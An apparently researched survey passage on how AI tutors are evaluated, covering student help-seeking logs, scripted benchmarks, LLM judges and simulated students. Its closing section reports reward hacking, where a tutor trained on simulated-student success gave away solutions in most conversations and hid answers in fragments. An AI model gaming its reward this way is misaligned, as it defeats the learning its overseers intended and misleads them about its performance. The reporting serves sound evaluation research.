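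With a chatbot, a student who wants to skip the work can ask for the answer. Several teams have sorted students' messages to see how often this happens. In *Changes in Help-Seeking Strategies Predict unaided Performance during AI-based Mathematical Learning* (Abdelghani, Kaiser and Murayama, 2026), 112 German ninth graders used a general-purpose chatbot to prepare for a mathematics test. Of their requests, 24% were for an answer and 22% were for the AI to check or confirm one. The rest were for explanations or methods. Requests for answers and confirmation became more common as the session went on.

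Students' stated aims for using the AI matched their later requests 33% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. *Regulating the AI Tutor* (2026), which used a very similar method with 98 adolescents, found that 21% of requests sought answers, although only 12% of students had said beforehand that they just wanted the final solutions.

The figures vary more widely for tutors built for a particular course. *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor* (2026) found that in 47 of 304 interactions (15%) in an introductory Python course, students asked the tutor to write the code, which the tutor was not supposed to do. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), only 3.5% of 142,526 messages from cybersecurity students asked for a solution. *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor* (2026) found that 1.6% of student messages asked for help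 with the solution. Another 4.4% asked what to do next, the second most common kind of message, even though the tutor was meant to make students work that out for themselves.

These percentages are not directly comparable, because some are shares of messages and others are shares of requests or whole interactions. The cybersecurity students sent between five and six messages per conversation. If each request for a solution came in a separate conversation, nearly 20% of conversations would have contained one. Chat logs also don't show when students copy a problem into a different chatbot, which is more tempting when the official tutor refuses to give answers. So a low rate of answer-seeking may mean that students are doing the work themselves or that they are getting answers elsewhere.

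Developers can't simply block such requests, either. When Udeshi and colleagues make Khanmigo less likely to give away answers, students soon find new ways to get them, and some of the improvement disappears. Some people keep asking for help even when they know it hurts their learning, as chess players did in an experiment described in Eedi's *AI in Education #7*. Players who could ask for tips whenever they wanted learned less than players who got tips at fixed intervals.

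It is harder to show that the mix of messages predicts learning. Abdelghani and colleagues tested their students afterwards without AI. After accounting for scores on an earlier test, they detected no link between students' scores and four measures from the logs: time in the chat, time spent reading replies, the share of requests that sought understanding, and how often students planned or checked their own work. With 89 students in the analysis, they could have reliably detected only a fairly strong link, with the four measures together explaining about another 10% of the variation in scores.

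In one study, students whose requests shifted toward explanations and methods during the session scored higher on the test than those whose requests shifted toward answers. This shift is a promising signal that an ordinary usage report would miss. It may not have caused the higher scores, though, since a student who starts to understand the topic will probably both ask better questions and do better on the test.

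### What usage records can establish

There is still a good case for counting practice, because practice causes learning in many settings. In an experiment by Roschelle and colleagues (2016), students who did their mathematics homework on ASSISTments, with immediate feedback, scored higher on a year-end standardized test than students whose schools kept their existing homework. The weakest students benefited most. Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, in *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains*, tested closer supervision of Khan Academy sessions in Indian schools. Khan Academy reports an effect of 0.45 SD, several times the effect in the Tennessee trial.

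Detailed records also suggest that different students learn a similar amount from an hour of real practice. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analyzed more than 612,000 interactions with online chemistry lessons at two-year colleges and found that students began with very different levels of knowledge but learned at nearly the same rate. If that holds elsewhere, the number of problems a student truly works through is a useful measure, though it is hard to tell which problems those were.

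Usage records are most conclusive when they show no use, since a student who never opened the tutor can't have learned from it directly. High use is less conclusive, partly because the software doesn't record what teachers do with the results. Eedi ran two trials of its ordinary platform, and only one found a clear gain. In that trial, teachers used students' wrong answers to plan the next lesson. In the other, only 33% of teachers used the platform in class, and most only set homework on it.

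The most informative routine records are answers that students give before getting any help. A first attempt at a new problem can't be copied from the tutor's explanation of that problem, so a rising success rate on first attempts is some evidence that a student is learning. Khan Academy's main measure for its exercises, for example, is the percentage of next questions that students answer correctly after using Khanmigo, counting only the questions they attempt without asking it again.

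That last condition is sensible, but it creates a new selection problem. Suppose 60 strong students get the next question right 80% of the time and 40 weak students get it right 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. If a new version of the tutor leads half of the weak students to ask for help again, the calculation excludes them, and the average rises to 67.5% even though nobody has learned more. Randomizing conversations doesn't prevent this, because the exclusion happens after random assignment. Reporting the number of students who asked for help again alongside the score would reveal the problem.

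The measure also covers only the next few minutes. Udeshi and colleagues report that more than 40 experiments in five months raised it by a total of 10%. However, students with the Eedi tutors did much better on follow-up questions but no better on the Star Maths test.

A platform could learn more by giving every student a few questions on a topic from several weeks earlier, with the tutor switched off, and counting both skipped questions and wrong answers. If it also withheld the tutor on some topics, chosen at random for each student, it could compare each student's later scores on topics studied with and without the tutor. Students would have to answer the questions under supervision, because unsupervised scores can rise while supervised ones fall, as they did on ALEKS.

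## Scripted benchmarks: how they are built and what a score counts

Trials and usage records both depend on students, so a developer who has to choose between ten models within days can't wait for either and usually turns to a scripted benchmark. Researchers write or collect students' messages in advance, a model replies to each one as the tutor, and a judge scores the replies against a rubric, a list of criteria. No student reads the replies, so the score measures only the tutor's behavior, an early step in the chain that ends with a standardized test.

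### Scoring one reply

Suppose a student writes that 1/3 + 1/4 = 2/7, adding the numerators and then the denominators. The model is instructed to help her without giving away the answer. The rubric and replies below are invented, but the weights and the formula come from *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the AI data company Scale AI.

Reply A is "Nice try, but 2/7 isn't right, because you added the tops and then the bottoms. Thirds and quarters are different-sized slices of a pizza. Cut both into twelfths and you get 4/12 + 3/12 = 7/12. Can you try 1/2 + 1/5 the same way?"

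Reply B is "Nice try, but 2/7 isn't right. You added the tops and then the bottoms, which doesn't work because a third of a pizza and a quarter of a pizza are slices of different sizes."

| Criterion (constructed) | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her that 2/7 is wrong | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Explains that she added tops and bottoms separately | +5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives her something specific to do next | +5 | 5 | 0 |
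| Uses a picture or an everyday example | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encourages her | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stays under 60 words | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives away 7/12 | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| Total | 18 available | 13 | 13 |

An LLM judge marks each criterion as pass or fail. A program adds up the weights of the criteria the reply meets, including the −5 for giving away the answer, and divides the total by the 18 points available. Both replies score 72%.

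The two replies would suit different students. If the student has never learned about common denominators, reply A gives her a worked example and a new problem to try, while reply B leaves her stuck. If she knows the method and just made a mistake, reply B is probably enough and reply A does her work for her. The rubric's author had to guess which was the case from a single line of arithmetic.

A single verdict can also change the score a lot. If the judge decides that mentioning different-sized slices counts as a next step, reply B's score rises from 72% to 100%. Benchmarks deal with this by averaging over many scenarios.

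### TutorBench

Srinivasa and colleagues averaged scores across 1,490 high school scenarios in biology, physics, chemistry, statistics, calculus and computer science. More than half include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work. The model has to explain something again to a confused student, assess a student's solution, or give a hint. Subject experts wrote an ideal reply to each scenario and turned it into 3 to 39 criteria, about ten on average. According to Siegel (2025), in a launch post also called *TutorBench*, experts wrote the opening questions, and language models helped draft the students' follow-up messages, which experts then edited.

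The judge is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. To check it, Scale AI had experts rate the replies to 250 scenarios, with three ratings for each criterion. The judge agreed with the experts at a rate of 0.78, slightly higher than the experts' rate of agreement with each other, 0.75. On the heavily weighted criteria, the judge had an F1 score of 0.82 against the experts' majority vote, and the best individual expert scored 0.91. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge passes replies it should fail or fails replies it should pass.

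Even a judge that matches a typical expert disagrees with an expert on about one criterion in five. Random disagreements mostly cancel out over 15,220 criteria, and the published margin of error is about one point. A consistent bias in the judge, such as scoring long replies too high, would not cancel out, and the margin of error would not include it.

Scale AI chose TutorBench's scenarios to be hard. It tried each candidate scenario on five leading models and kept it only if at least three of them scored below 50%. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.65% and GPT-5 scored 55.33%, effectively a tie. Scale Labs' public leaderboard page, *TutorBench*, concludes that even the best model "fails nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria". That overstates the result, because scores on the rejected scenarios would have been higher. The 55% is therefore a poor measure of how often a model replies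 well to an ordinary student.

The filter leaves room for scores to rise, but most newer models have not improved. Muse Spark, from Meta, leads with 68.55%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.62%. GPT-5.2 scored 53.49%, below GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 52.99%, below Gemini 2.5 Pro. No listed model has a date later than March 2026 in its name, so the leaderboard leaves out the strongest current models.

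Small teams can also score well. *New Tutoring Benchmarks Continue to Reveal Gaps in AI Models*, from the newsletter edtechinsiders, quotes an investor who teaches at Stanford and saw a student team reach the TutorBench leaderboard within a few weeks. She takes this as a sign of how fast AI tutors are improving, but it could equally mean that a team can quickly tune a tutor to a rubric. The score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

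### MathTutorBench and a judge trained on teachers

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) has seven tasks built from school mathematics problems and dialogues with human teachers. Five have reference answers that a program can compare with the model's. In these, the model solves 1,319 word problems, breaks solutions into guiding questions, decides whether a student's solution is right, finds the first wrong step, and works out the right answer after a student has proposed a wrong one. In the other two, it writes the teacher's next message, once with a short prompt and once with detailed teaching instructions. These two use 1,150 short dialogues and 327 longer ones.

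There is no answer key for a teacher's message, so these tasks need a judge. The researchers first tried prompting existing language models to choose between a novice tutor's reply and an expert teacher's improved version. The models picked the expert's version less than 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A small model that the researchers trained on about 8,100 pairs of replies reached 84% on 482 test pairs.

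MathTutorBench reports a win rate, the share of dialogues in which a trained judge prefers the model's message to the human teacher's. The judge learned from pairs of replies in which the better one had more of the desired features, such as a guiding question, and a reply that contained part of the solution counted as worse. A high win rate therefore means the model guides students and holds back solutions in the way the researchers wanted.

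The project's public leaderboard, *A Benchmark for Measuring Open-ended Pedagogical Capabilities of LLM Tutors*, still lists only the eight models from the 2025 launch.

### Competitions to build the judge

BEA, an annual workshop on language technology for education, runs shared tasks, in which teams compete on the same data. In 2023 the teams built systems that wrote the teacher's replies, and in 2025 they built systems that judged replies.

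Kochmar, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BEA 2025 Shared Task on Pedagogical Ability Assessment*, collected mathematics dialogues that end with a student's mistake or confusion, with replies from seven language models and from human tutors. Annotators labeled each reply "Yes", "To some extent" or "No" on four questions:

- Does it recognize that the student made a mistake?
- Does it point to where the mistake is?
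- Does it offer useful guidance, such as a hint, without revealing the answer?
- Does it make clear what the student should do next?

More than 50 teams built automatic judges using 2,476 labeled replies, then predicted the labels of 1,547 others. The best F1 scores were 0.72 for recognizing the mistake, 0.71 for the next step, 0.60 for locating the mistake and 0.58 for guidance, the skill closest to what most people mean by teaching. On guidance, the most accurate system matched the annotators' label 71% of the time, but a program that always answered "Yes" would have matched it 53% of the time.

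The annotators did not fully agree with each other either. Their agreement was about 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One dialogue that shows why is about a problem in which seven people share 42 cookies, 63 pieces of candy and 21 brownies, and each person gets "the same number of each dessert". GPT-4 told the student that 6 cookies, 9 pieces of candy and 3 brownies each was correct. These add up to 18, which was also a human expert's answer, but the annotators marked GPT-4's reply "No" on all four questions. Whether the student had made a mistake depends on how one reads the problem, and Kochmar and colleagues blame its ambiguous wording for the teams' poor results on this dialogue.

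BEA did not repeat the competition in 2026, and its *First Call for Papers* announced shared tasks on English vocabulary and on scoring short answers in German. The most recent scores on the 2025 dialogues come from *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026), which used an automatic judge to rate new replies by four newer models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models scored 91.5% to 100% on recognizing the mistake but only 46.5% to 63.5% on making the next step clear. As far as the judge can be trusted, scores for making the next step clear still separate good models from better ones, but scores for recognizing the mistake no longer do.

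### Solving problems and tutoring

A model that solves more problems does not necessarily write better tutoring replies, as the launch results of MathTutorBench show most clearly. The table lists six of the eight models.

| Model | Solves the problem | Finds the right answer after a student's wrong one | Win rate against teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro (Google, trained for teaching) | 94% | 74% | 64% |
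| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 19% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 84% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (trained for mathematics) | 88% | 49% | 6% |
| SocraticLM 7B (Qwen2.5-Math retrained for tutoring) | 73% | 23% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 13% | 64% |

Macina and colleagues describe a trade-off between solving problems and tutoring well. The best evidence for it comes from retraining Qwen2.5-Math for tutoring, which raised its win rate from 6% to 39% but left it solving fewer problems and almost useless at judging whether a student's solution was right. Across all eight models, though, the correlation between solving and win rate is about −0.06, so one barely predicts the other. LearnLM did well on both.

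Part of the explanation is that the judge learned to mark down complete solutions. A model trained to write them out will do so when a student makes a mistake, but instructions can often change this. GPT-4o's win rate rose from 50% to 82% when the prompt listed the desired teaching behaviors, so the score partly measures the prompt.

The last row of the table shows how a win rate can mislead on its own. Llama 3.2 3B tied with LearnLM for the best win rate, but when the student had already proposed a wrong answer, it reached the right one only 13% of the time. It could write what looked like good guidance on a problem it couldn't solve, and a student who followed its questions might well reach a wrong answer.

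*From Solver to Tutor* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on elementary and middle school mathematics and found that the leading ones excelled at tasks with checkable answers but struggled to apply teaching principles. The lower TutorBench scores of several newer models are consistent with this, because the same companies' models became much better at mathematics over that period. Specializing a model for education does not guarantee better results. On ELBench, another 2026 benchmark, two such models failed to lead on either education module, according to edtechinsiders.

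### Educators in the student's seat

Google's *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (LearnLM Team, 2025) replaced the script with live conversation. In May 2025, 189 educators played students in 49 scenarios, each of which gave them a subject, a learning goal, a personality and an opening message. The educators talked to two models in turn without knowing which was which. The conversations were separate, so each model could lead the student in its own way.

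Then 206 educators and experts read the transcripts, with about three readers for each of the 1,333 pairs. They filled in a 25-item rubric and chose the better tutor. Excluding ties, they preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73% of its comparisons, ranging from 61% against ChatGPT-4o to 82% against GPT-4o, an older version of the same OpenAI model.

The educators who had played the students did not share this preference. They ranked Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equally when asked which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal. One said of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but added that it was no good as a tutor. The LearnLM Team thinks that what students find helpful in the moment often differs from sound teaching. That is plausible, given how badly students judged their own learning in Turkey and at Middlebury. But no one compared either group's preferences with test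 scores, so the evaluation can't show which group was right.

Google also had an interest in the outcome. It had added the teaching abilities of its LearnLM model to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it worked with outside specialists to develop the rubric from similar principles. Hiding the models' names prevents favoritism toward a brand, but not toward a style that Google had trained Gemini to have. Gemini's ratings on five principles, from managing how much the student has to take in to stimulating curiosity, all fell between 82% and 84.4%, so the readers may have rated their overall impression instead of judging each principle separately.

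The educators were also adults pretending not to know the material, and the models in the comparison are now old. Repeating the study with current models would mean hiring several hundred people again, and the LearnLM Team lists the expense among the study's limitations.

### When the right move depends on the moment

The paper introducing TutorMoments, a 2026 benchmark, criticizes earlier benchmarks for rewarding the same behavior in every situation. *When Help is Unhelpful*, by Zhang, Ross and colleagues, argues that a tutor should sometimes make a problem easier and sometimes ask for harder thinking, and that a test should check whether the tutor chose correctly.

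The researchers started with transcripts of real one-to-one mathematics sessions between human tutors and US students in grades 2 to 7. Twenty-seven experienced mathematics teachers marked about 1,500 moments where the tutor should have given support or pushed the student further. To test a model, the researchers stop the transcript at one of these moments and let the model take over as tutor for three messages, while another language model plays the student. An LLM judge then decides whether the tested model did what most of the teachers thought was needed, without helping too much.

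When the prompt only asked for good tutoring, the seven models often gave too much help and rarely pushed students to think harder. Every model did better when the prompt spelled out the trade-off. *TutorMoments* (2026), a summary by Ai2, the research institute that led the project, reports that the human tutors in the transcripts pushed appropriately in only 18% of the moments that called for it. Ai2 warns against concluding that AI tutors are better than people, because the teachers were looking for moments that could have gone better.

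Such judgments are hard even for teachers. When several teachers commented on whether a moment called for support, all of them agreed in 68% of cases, compared with 63% for whether to push the student further. The LLM judge detects support well, with an F1 of 0.93 against the teachers' descriptions. But it misses nearly half of the pushes for harder thinking that the teachers noticed, so scores for pushing students may be too low for both models and humans.

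### What a scripted reply can't show

The student in TutorBench never replies, which puts tutors that teach by asking questions at a disadvantage. Srinivasa and colleagues tested ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed to guide students through a problem. It scored 46.94%, against 55.33% for GPT-5. They explain that study mode often ends a message with a question and waits, so the judge reads an incomplete response. This accounts for only part of the gap, because study mode's complete responses were also shorter and met fewer criteria, and in one example it told a student that a flawed solution was solid.

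The fractions rubric would also give a good question a low score. Suppose a tutor replied only, "Is 2/7 bigger or smaller than 1/3?" A student who works it out will see that adding 1/4 to 1/3 made her total smaller, and she may find the mistake herself. Under the constructed rubric, the question earns 5 points for giving her something to do and 1 for being short, or 33%. The question's value depends on what she does next, which the script leaves out. Some students would ignore it, and *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that real students often bypass this kind of guidance.

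Much of a tutor's job is to remember what a student got wrong last week, return to it after a gap, and reduce help as she improves. Scenarios with a single reply test none of this. Even a few more turns can change a model's score. In MathTutorBench, Llama 3.2 3B had a win rate of 64% in short dialogues, which average three turns, and 45% in longer ones, which average six. LearnLM was the only model whose win rate held steady. *SIT-Eval* (2026) tries to address part of this problem by generating the dialogue as it goes and scoring every turn, but a conversation is still far shorter than a term.

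Many rubrics penalize giving the answer, whatever the student's situation. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a mathematics benchmark with images, marks down any reply that contains the full solution. Neagu and colleagues found that four benchmarks and rubrics they examined, including MathTutorBench and LearnLM's, all count not revealing the answer as a sign of good tutoring. TutorBench is more careful, applying the penalty where the task is to give a hint and rewarding full explanations elsewhere. The Turkish experiment is a good reason to worry about giving answers on request, but its students could get every answer that way, so it doesn't show that a student who has failed three times should get another hint instead of the answer.

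A language model used as a judge can favor the same kinds of answers as the models it scores. *CSTutorBench* (2026), a small test of tutors for block-based programming, first tried small language models as judges and found them far too lenient, then switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and still needed four versions of the rubric and instructions. Zhang and colleagues note that models may prefer their own writing. Their main judge is Claude Opus 4.8, and Ai2's charts list two Claude models first on two of the three measures. In one of Google's side tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each tutor had spotted a student's mistake and also came first, 1.6 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

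These results don't prove favoritism. Claude Sonnet 4 judges TutorBench, yet at launch the Claude models trailed Google's and OpenAI's best. A subtler problem is bias toward a style that all the models share. TutorBench's style criteria include formatting such as headings and bullet points, which language models produce readily and a confused 15-year-old may not need. Checking the judge against experts helps only to the extent that experts reading a transcript favor what helps students.

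Public test items can end up in the training data of new models. Macina and colleagues call tests like their own problem-solving task "saturated, and contaminated", since its questions come from GSM8k, a set of word problems that has been public since 2021. They kept the task only to compare solving with teaching. Many of their tutoring dialogues are also public, and they warn that models could learn to score well with the trained judge without teaching well. Scale AI published only a sample of 30 scenarios at first but planned to release the rest. A developer can partly guard against contamination by writing new scenarios and keeping them private, but outsiders then can't check the results.

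### The case for testing this way

Benchmark builders mostly accept these limits. Macina and colleagues say that their benchmark should help choose models for studies with people, and Ai2 says that its scores measure tutor behavior, not learning. Their main argument for scripted benchmarks is that they take less human effort. Scoring one model on TutorBench takes 15,220 verdicts. Scale AI needed 69 experts to rate 2,475 criteria three times each, and would need a similar effort for every new model if it had no automatic judge. Northcutt and colleagues measured learning gains for the GRE, but they needed 2,383 people.

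Scripted benchmarks are also repeatable, so a developer can run the same scenarios before and after changing a prompt and compare the results. In a similar test on live conversations, Udeshi and colleagues gave Khanmigo each student's mastery level for a skill and prompted it to adapt. The reading level of its replies fell by about 6%, a change that a person reading a few transcripts would probably miss.

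The strongest argument for scripted tests is that they catch bad replies before a child sees them. Khan Academy has a public set of mathematics conversations that tests whether a tutor notices mistakes. When the LearnLM Team ran it in 2025, GPT-4o handled 66% of wrong answers correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model overall, scored 80%. In CSTutorBench, 11 models ranged from 41% to 94% in accuracy about what programming blocks do, and the weaker ones invented functions the blocks don't have. A school doesn't need a trial to reject a tutor that teaches false things, and a few hundred scripted questions can identify such a tutor in an afternoon.

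Scripted tests can also cover students who might be few in a trial. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) draws on published case studies of students with learning and behavioral difficulties to write 923 dialogues. The best of 11 models met the rubric in only 55.8% of cases when it had to write a reply. The models did better at picking a suitable strategy from a list, so a multiple-choice test of teaching knowledge would have overstated how well they reply to students.

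A benchmark catches only the faults it tests for. MathTutorBench has no test for harmful replies, as Macina and colleagues point out, so a high score is not evidence that a tutor is safe. According to edtechinsiders, most education companies don't run any of these research benchmarks on their own products. A company that uses a well-tested model still has to test its own tutor, because changing the prompt can affect the results as much as changing the model.

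A score can therefore support a narrow claim about a model's replies. Claude Sonnet 4 graded Muse Spark's replies to 1,490 difficult, prewritten scenarios in science, mathematics and computing, and gave them 68.55% of the points that experts had made available. Muse Spark beat GPT-5.4 Pro by 12 percentage points, far more than the margin of error, which is a good reason for a developer to try Muse Spark first. The benchmark has no data on whether students would also learn more from it.

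## Simulated students compared with real ones

Some developers have a second language model play the student for a whole conversation, while TutorMoments does so for a few messages. Researchers call such a model a simulated student.

A simulated student can have thousands of twenty-turn conversations with a tutor. As with a scripted benchmark, a developer can rerun the test after every change without exposing children to the tutor's mistakes. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that research with real students also requires consent, privacy protection and money, and that some students drop out. Developers also use simulated students to train tutors, because training takes far more practice conversations than a school could supply.

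### How the method works

In the simplest version, a developer prompts a model to act as a student with a given profile and set of errors, such as "You are a shy 12-year-old who adds fractions by adding the tops and then the bottoms." The model attempts some problems, talks to the tutor, and then attempts similar problems as a post-test. The rise in its score is the simulated learning gain, and the developer prefers the tutor that produces the largest rise.

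Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction*, built a more elaborate simulator that keeps a numerical record of what the student knows. Each concept has a mastery level between 0 and 1, and a separate language model rates the difficulty of the tutor's explanation on the same scale. If the explanation is slightly harder than the student's current level, mastery rises:

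new mastery = mastery + learning rate × (1 − mastery)

Suppose a student has a mastery of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.5, and can follow explanations up to 0.3 above her level. An explanation rated 0.6 raises her mastery to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. One rated 0.8 is too hard and leaves her mastery at 0.4. The simulator also includes forgetting, frustration, boredom and misconceptions that a confusing explanation can trigger.

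The formula makes the simulator's assumptions easy to inspect, but it also defines good teaching in advance. A simulated student gains when the tutor's explanations have the right rated difficulty, whether or not a real child would learn from them. A language model made up the student profiles, including the learning rates, so they don't come from measurements of children.

### Pretending not to know

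Yuan and colleagues describe a "competence paradox" in using language models to simulate students. A model that can solve a problem cannot "unknow" the solution, so it has to act as if it didn't know it. Its mistakes may then be superficial slips in otherwise expert reasoning. A student who adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators should make that mistake on every similar problem and still be able to do what she has already learned.

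Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, measured how poorly language models imitate pupils. They had 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 gave to reading comprehension questions. They asked six models to answer the same questions the way a typical fifth grader would, and told them in the prompt that the student may not always answer correctly.

The researchers split the pupils into two groups, which averaged 68.7% and 66.1%. The models averaged 95.6% to 98.5%. The pupils' scores were also widely spread, while the models' scores bunched near the top. Random guessing averaged only 37.8%, but its spread of scores resembled the pupils' more closely than any model's did.

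Newer models may make the problem worse. Gemini 3.7 Flash was less realistic than the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and GPT-5.4 less realistic than GPT-4o-mini. Balog and Bakken got more realistic results by limiting how many facts from the text a model could use when answering. This suggests that restricting a model's information works better than asking it to pretend.

A tutoring conversation adds another difficulty, because the model must also simulate learning. Suppose the tutor explains common denominators, and the simulated student writes "oh, I get it now" and solves 1/2 + 1/5. The model could already solve that problem before the lesson. It may have stopped making the mistake because the prompt described a student in a lesson, and students in lessons usually understand in the end. A muddled explanation might have produced the same improvement.

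A developer can partly check for this by giving some simulated students a tutor that only makes small talk. If they improve as much as those given the real tutor, the gain doesn't come from the teaching. A more demanding check is to compare the simulator's progress with records of real learners. Yuan and colleagues propose a five-level label for how well a simulator specifies its student, and only the top level requires the simulated student's learning to match human data.

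### Looking like a student

Jiang and colleagues tested their simulator with a version of the Turing test. Four education experts saw 100 sets of three replies to the same tutor message. In each set, one reply came from a real student on a question-and-answer platform, one from the simulator and one from an older simulator. The experts chose the reply that seemed most authentic.

They picked the real student 42.1% of the time, the new simulator 41.7% and the older one 17.2%. These figures add up to 101%, so at least one is slightly off. With at most 400 choices, the margin of error on each is at least ±5 points, so the test could have missed a modest difference between the new simulator and real students. The new simulator's replies were still much more convincing than the older one's.

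Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, using about 1,900 real chats between middle school students and human tutors on Eedi's platform. The researchers gave a simulator part of a chat, had it write the student's next message, and compared that message with the one the student actually wrote. The table shows three of their seven measures.

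| How often the simulated message matched the real one | GPT-4.1, told to act like a student | Small model trained on the real chats | GPT-4.1, given a summary of the student's behavior in that chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type of message, such as an answer or a question | 50% | 68% | 51% |
| Right when the student was right, wrong when she was wrong | 59% | 58% | 68% |
| Same error, when the student made one | 2% | 5% | 19% |

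GPT-4.1 did reasonably well on the second measure mostly because it usually answered correctly, and so did the real students. The prompted models also wrote too much. Real students averaged about 4 words per message, while GPT-4.1 averaged about 11 even with an example chat to imitate. When a tutor asked one student whether he was happy to enter his answer, he wrote "yes". A prompted model wrote "Yes, thanks — I'll enter D."

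The third measure matters most for testing tutors, because a tutor has to work out what went wrong before it can help. A tutor that practices on simulated students will mostly see errors that the real students in those conversations did not make. Even when the simulation was given a summary of the real student's behavior in the same chat, the match rose to only 19%. The highest achievable match is unknown, since nobody can predict exactly what a 13-year-old will type next, but it is probably well above 5%. Three people with experience teaching or tutoring mathematics checked a sample of the messages, and their judgments mostly agreed with the automatic scores.

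### Reacting like a student

A simulator could do well on all of these tests and still be useless for choosing between tutors. Suppose tutor A explains a method and tutor B asks questions until the student finds it herself. Among real students, 40% pass an unaided test after working with tutor A and 55% after working with tutor B. A simulator that writes exactly like a child but passes 90% of the time after either tutor would make the tutors look equally good.

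A less convincing simulator could be more useful. If it passed 60% of the time after A and 75% after B, its scores would be too high, but a developer could still use them to pick the better tutor. Developers need a simulator that responds to differences in teaching the way real students do. To check this, researchers would have to randomly assign real students to several tutors, give the same tutors to simulated students and compare the results. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Scarlatos and colleagues did this.

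In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer by separately scoring how closely simulated students resembled real ones and how they responded to teaching. They built one simulator for each of 60 real learners: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write in English and 15 mathematics students. They trained each simulator first on records from many learners, then on those of its own learner.

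| | Matches the learner's own responses: GPT-5.4 | Matches the learner's own responses: StudentSim | Reaches the correct response after guidance: GPT-5.4 | Reaches the correct response after guidance: StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English writing | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

Maia2, a model that predicts human chess moves, matched players' moves 45% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.4. But it can't read a tutor's explanation, so it switched to the better move only 27% of the time.

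The second score, "guidance responsiveness", measures only whether a simulator reaches the correct response after guidance, regardless of what the real learner would have done. In Eedi's 2025 trial, 65% of students got a question right on the second try after reading a hint. A simulator that imitated those students would score about 0.65, lower than one that always answered correctly after a hint. For chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the guidance, so the records don't show how the real learners would have responded to it.

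Yang and colleagues chose the measure because a tutor can't learn from a simulator that ignores its guidance. That is a good reason to require some responsiveness, but not to treat a score of 0.91 as more realistic than 0.72. StudentSim's lead on the first score is better evidence of realism, though in mathematics the lead is only about 3 points.

*ParaStudent* (2025) compares how real and simulated programming students engaged with feedback from an AI tutor. On one measure of engagement, the best simulator trained on student data was off by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.21 for a prompted GPT-5. Another trained simulator was off by 0.22, so training on student data did not always help. Engagement with feedback is only a step towards learning.

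Direct comparisons between simulated and real classes are rare and small. *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (Rumble, Zarrin and colleagues, 2026) first tested a university tutor on 14,143 interactions with simulated students with six different profiles. When eight real students in the same course used the tutor, their experience differed from the simulation's predictions across its chat, tutoring and quiz modes. Eight survey responses are too few to show how large the difference is, and the survey did not test what the students had learned.

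### Training a tutor on simulated students

A flawed simulator does more damage in training than in testing, because the tutor adapts to the simulator's flaws. In reinforcement learning, a model has many conversations, receives a score called a reward after each, and gradually does more of whatever earned high rewards.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a small tutor this way on 10,000 mathematics problems. The student was Llama 3.1 8B, a model weak enough to get many of the problems wrong without being told to. After each conversation, it tried the same problem again several times, and the tutor's reward was the share of correct answers. In some versions, the tutor also lost points when an LLM judge rated its teaching as poor, for example because it had given away the solution.

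| Tutor | Rise in the simulated student's success rate | Conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11 points | 29.3% |
| Trained on student success alone | 36 points | 89.5% |
| Trained with a strong penalty for poor teaching | 21 points | 5.4% |

Of the three tutors, the one with no penalty scored highest on the measure it was trained on, but it did so by giving away the solution in nine conversations out of ten. The simulated student could still see the conversation when it tried the problem again, so it could copy any answer the tutor had written out. Tutors with low penalties also used less obvious shortcuts, such as breaking the answer into fragments like "2+3=?". Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues did not test any of the tutors with real students.

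To improve the test, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, gave the simulated student a new problem similar to the one in the lesson. The student could see its own messages from the lesson but not the tutor's. The researchers also added two strict rules that penalized the tutor for stating something false or handing over the solution.

Even with the better test, a tutor trained without the rules gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for one trained with them. The simulated student learned almost the same amount from both, with gains of 0.23 and 0.25. Each gain is the share of the possible improvement that the student achieved, so going from 40% to 55% correct counts as 15/60, or 0.25.

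Macina and colleagues explain that the simulated student gained as much from copying a solution into its own messages as from working it out. It did not show the loss that real students suffered in the Turkish experiment, so a tutor trained with it could not learn to avoid causing that loss.

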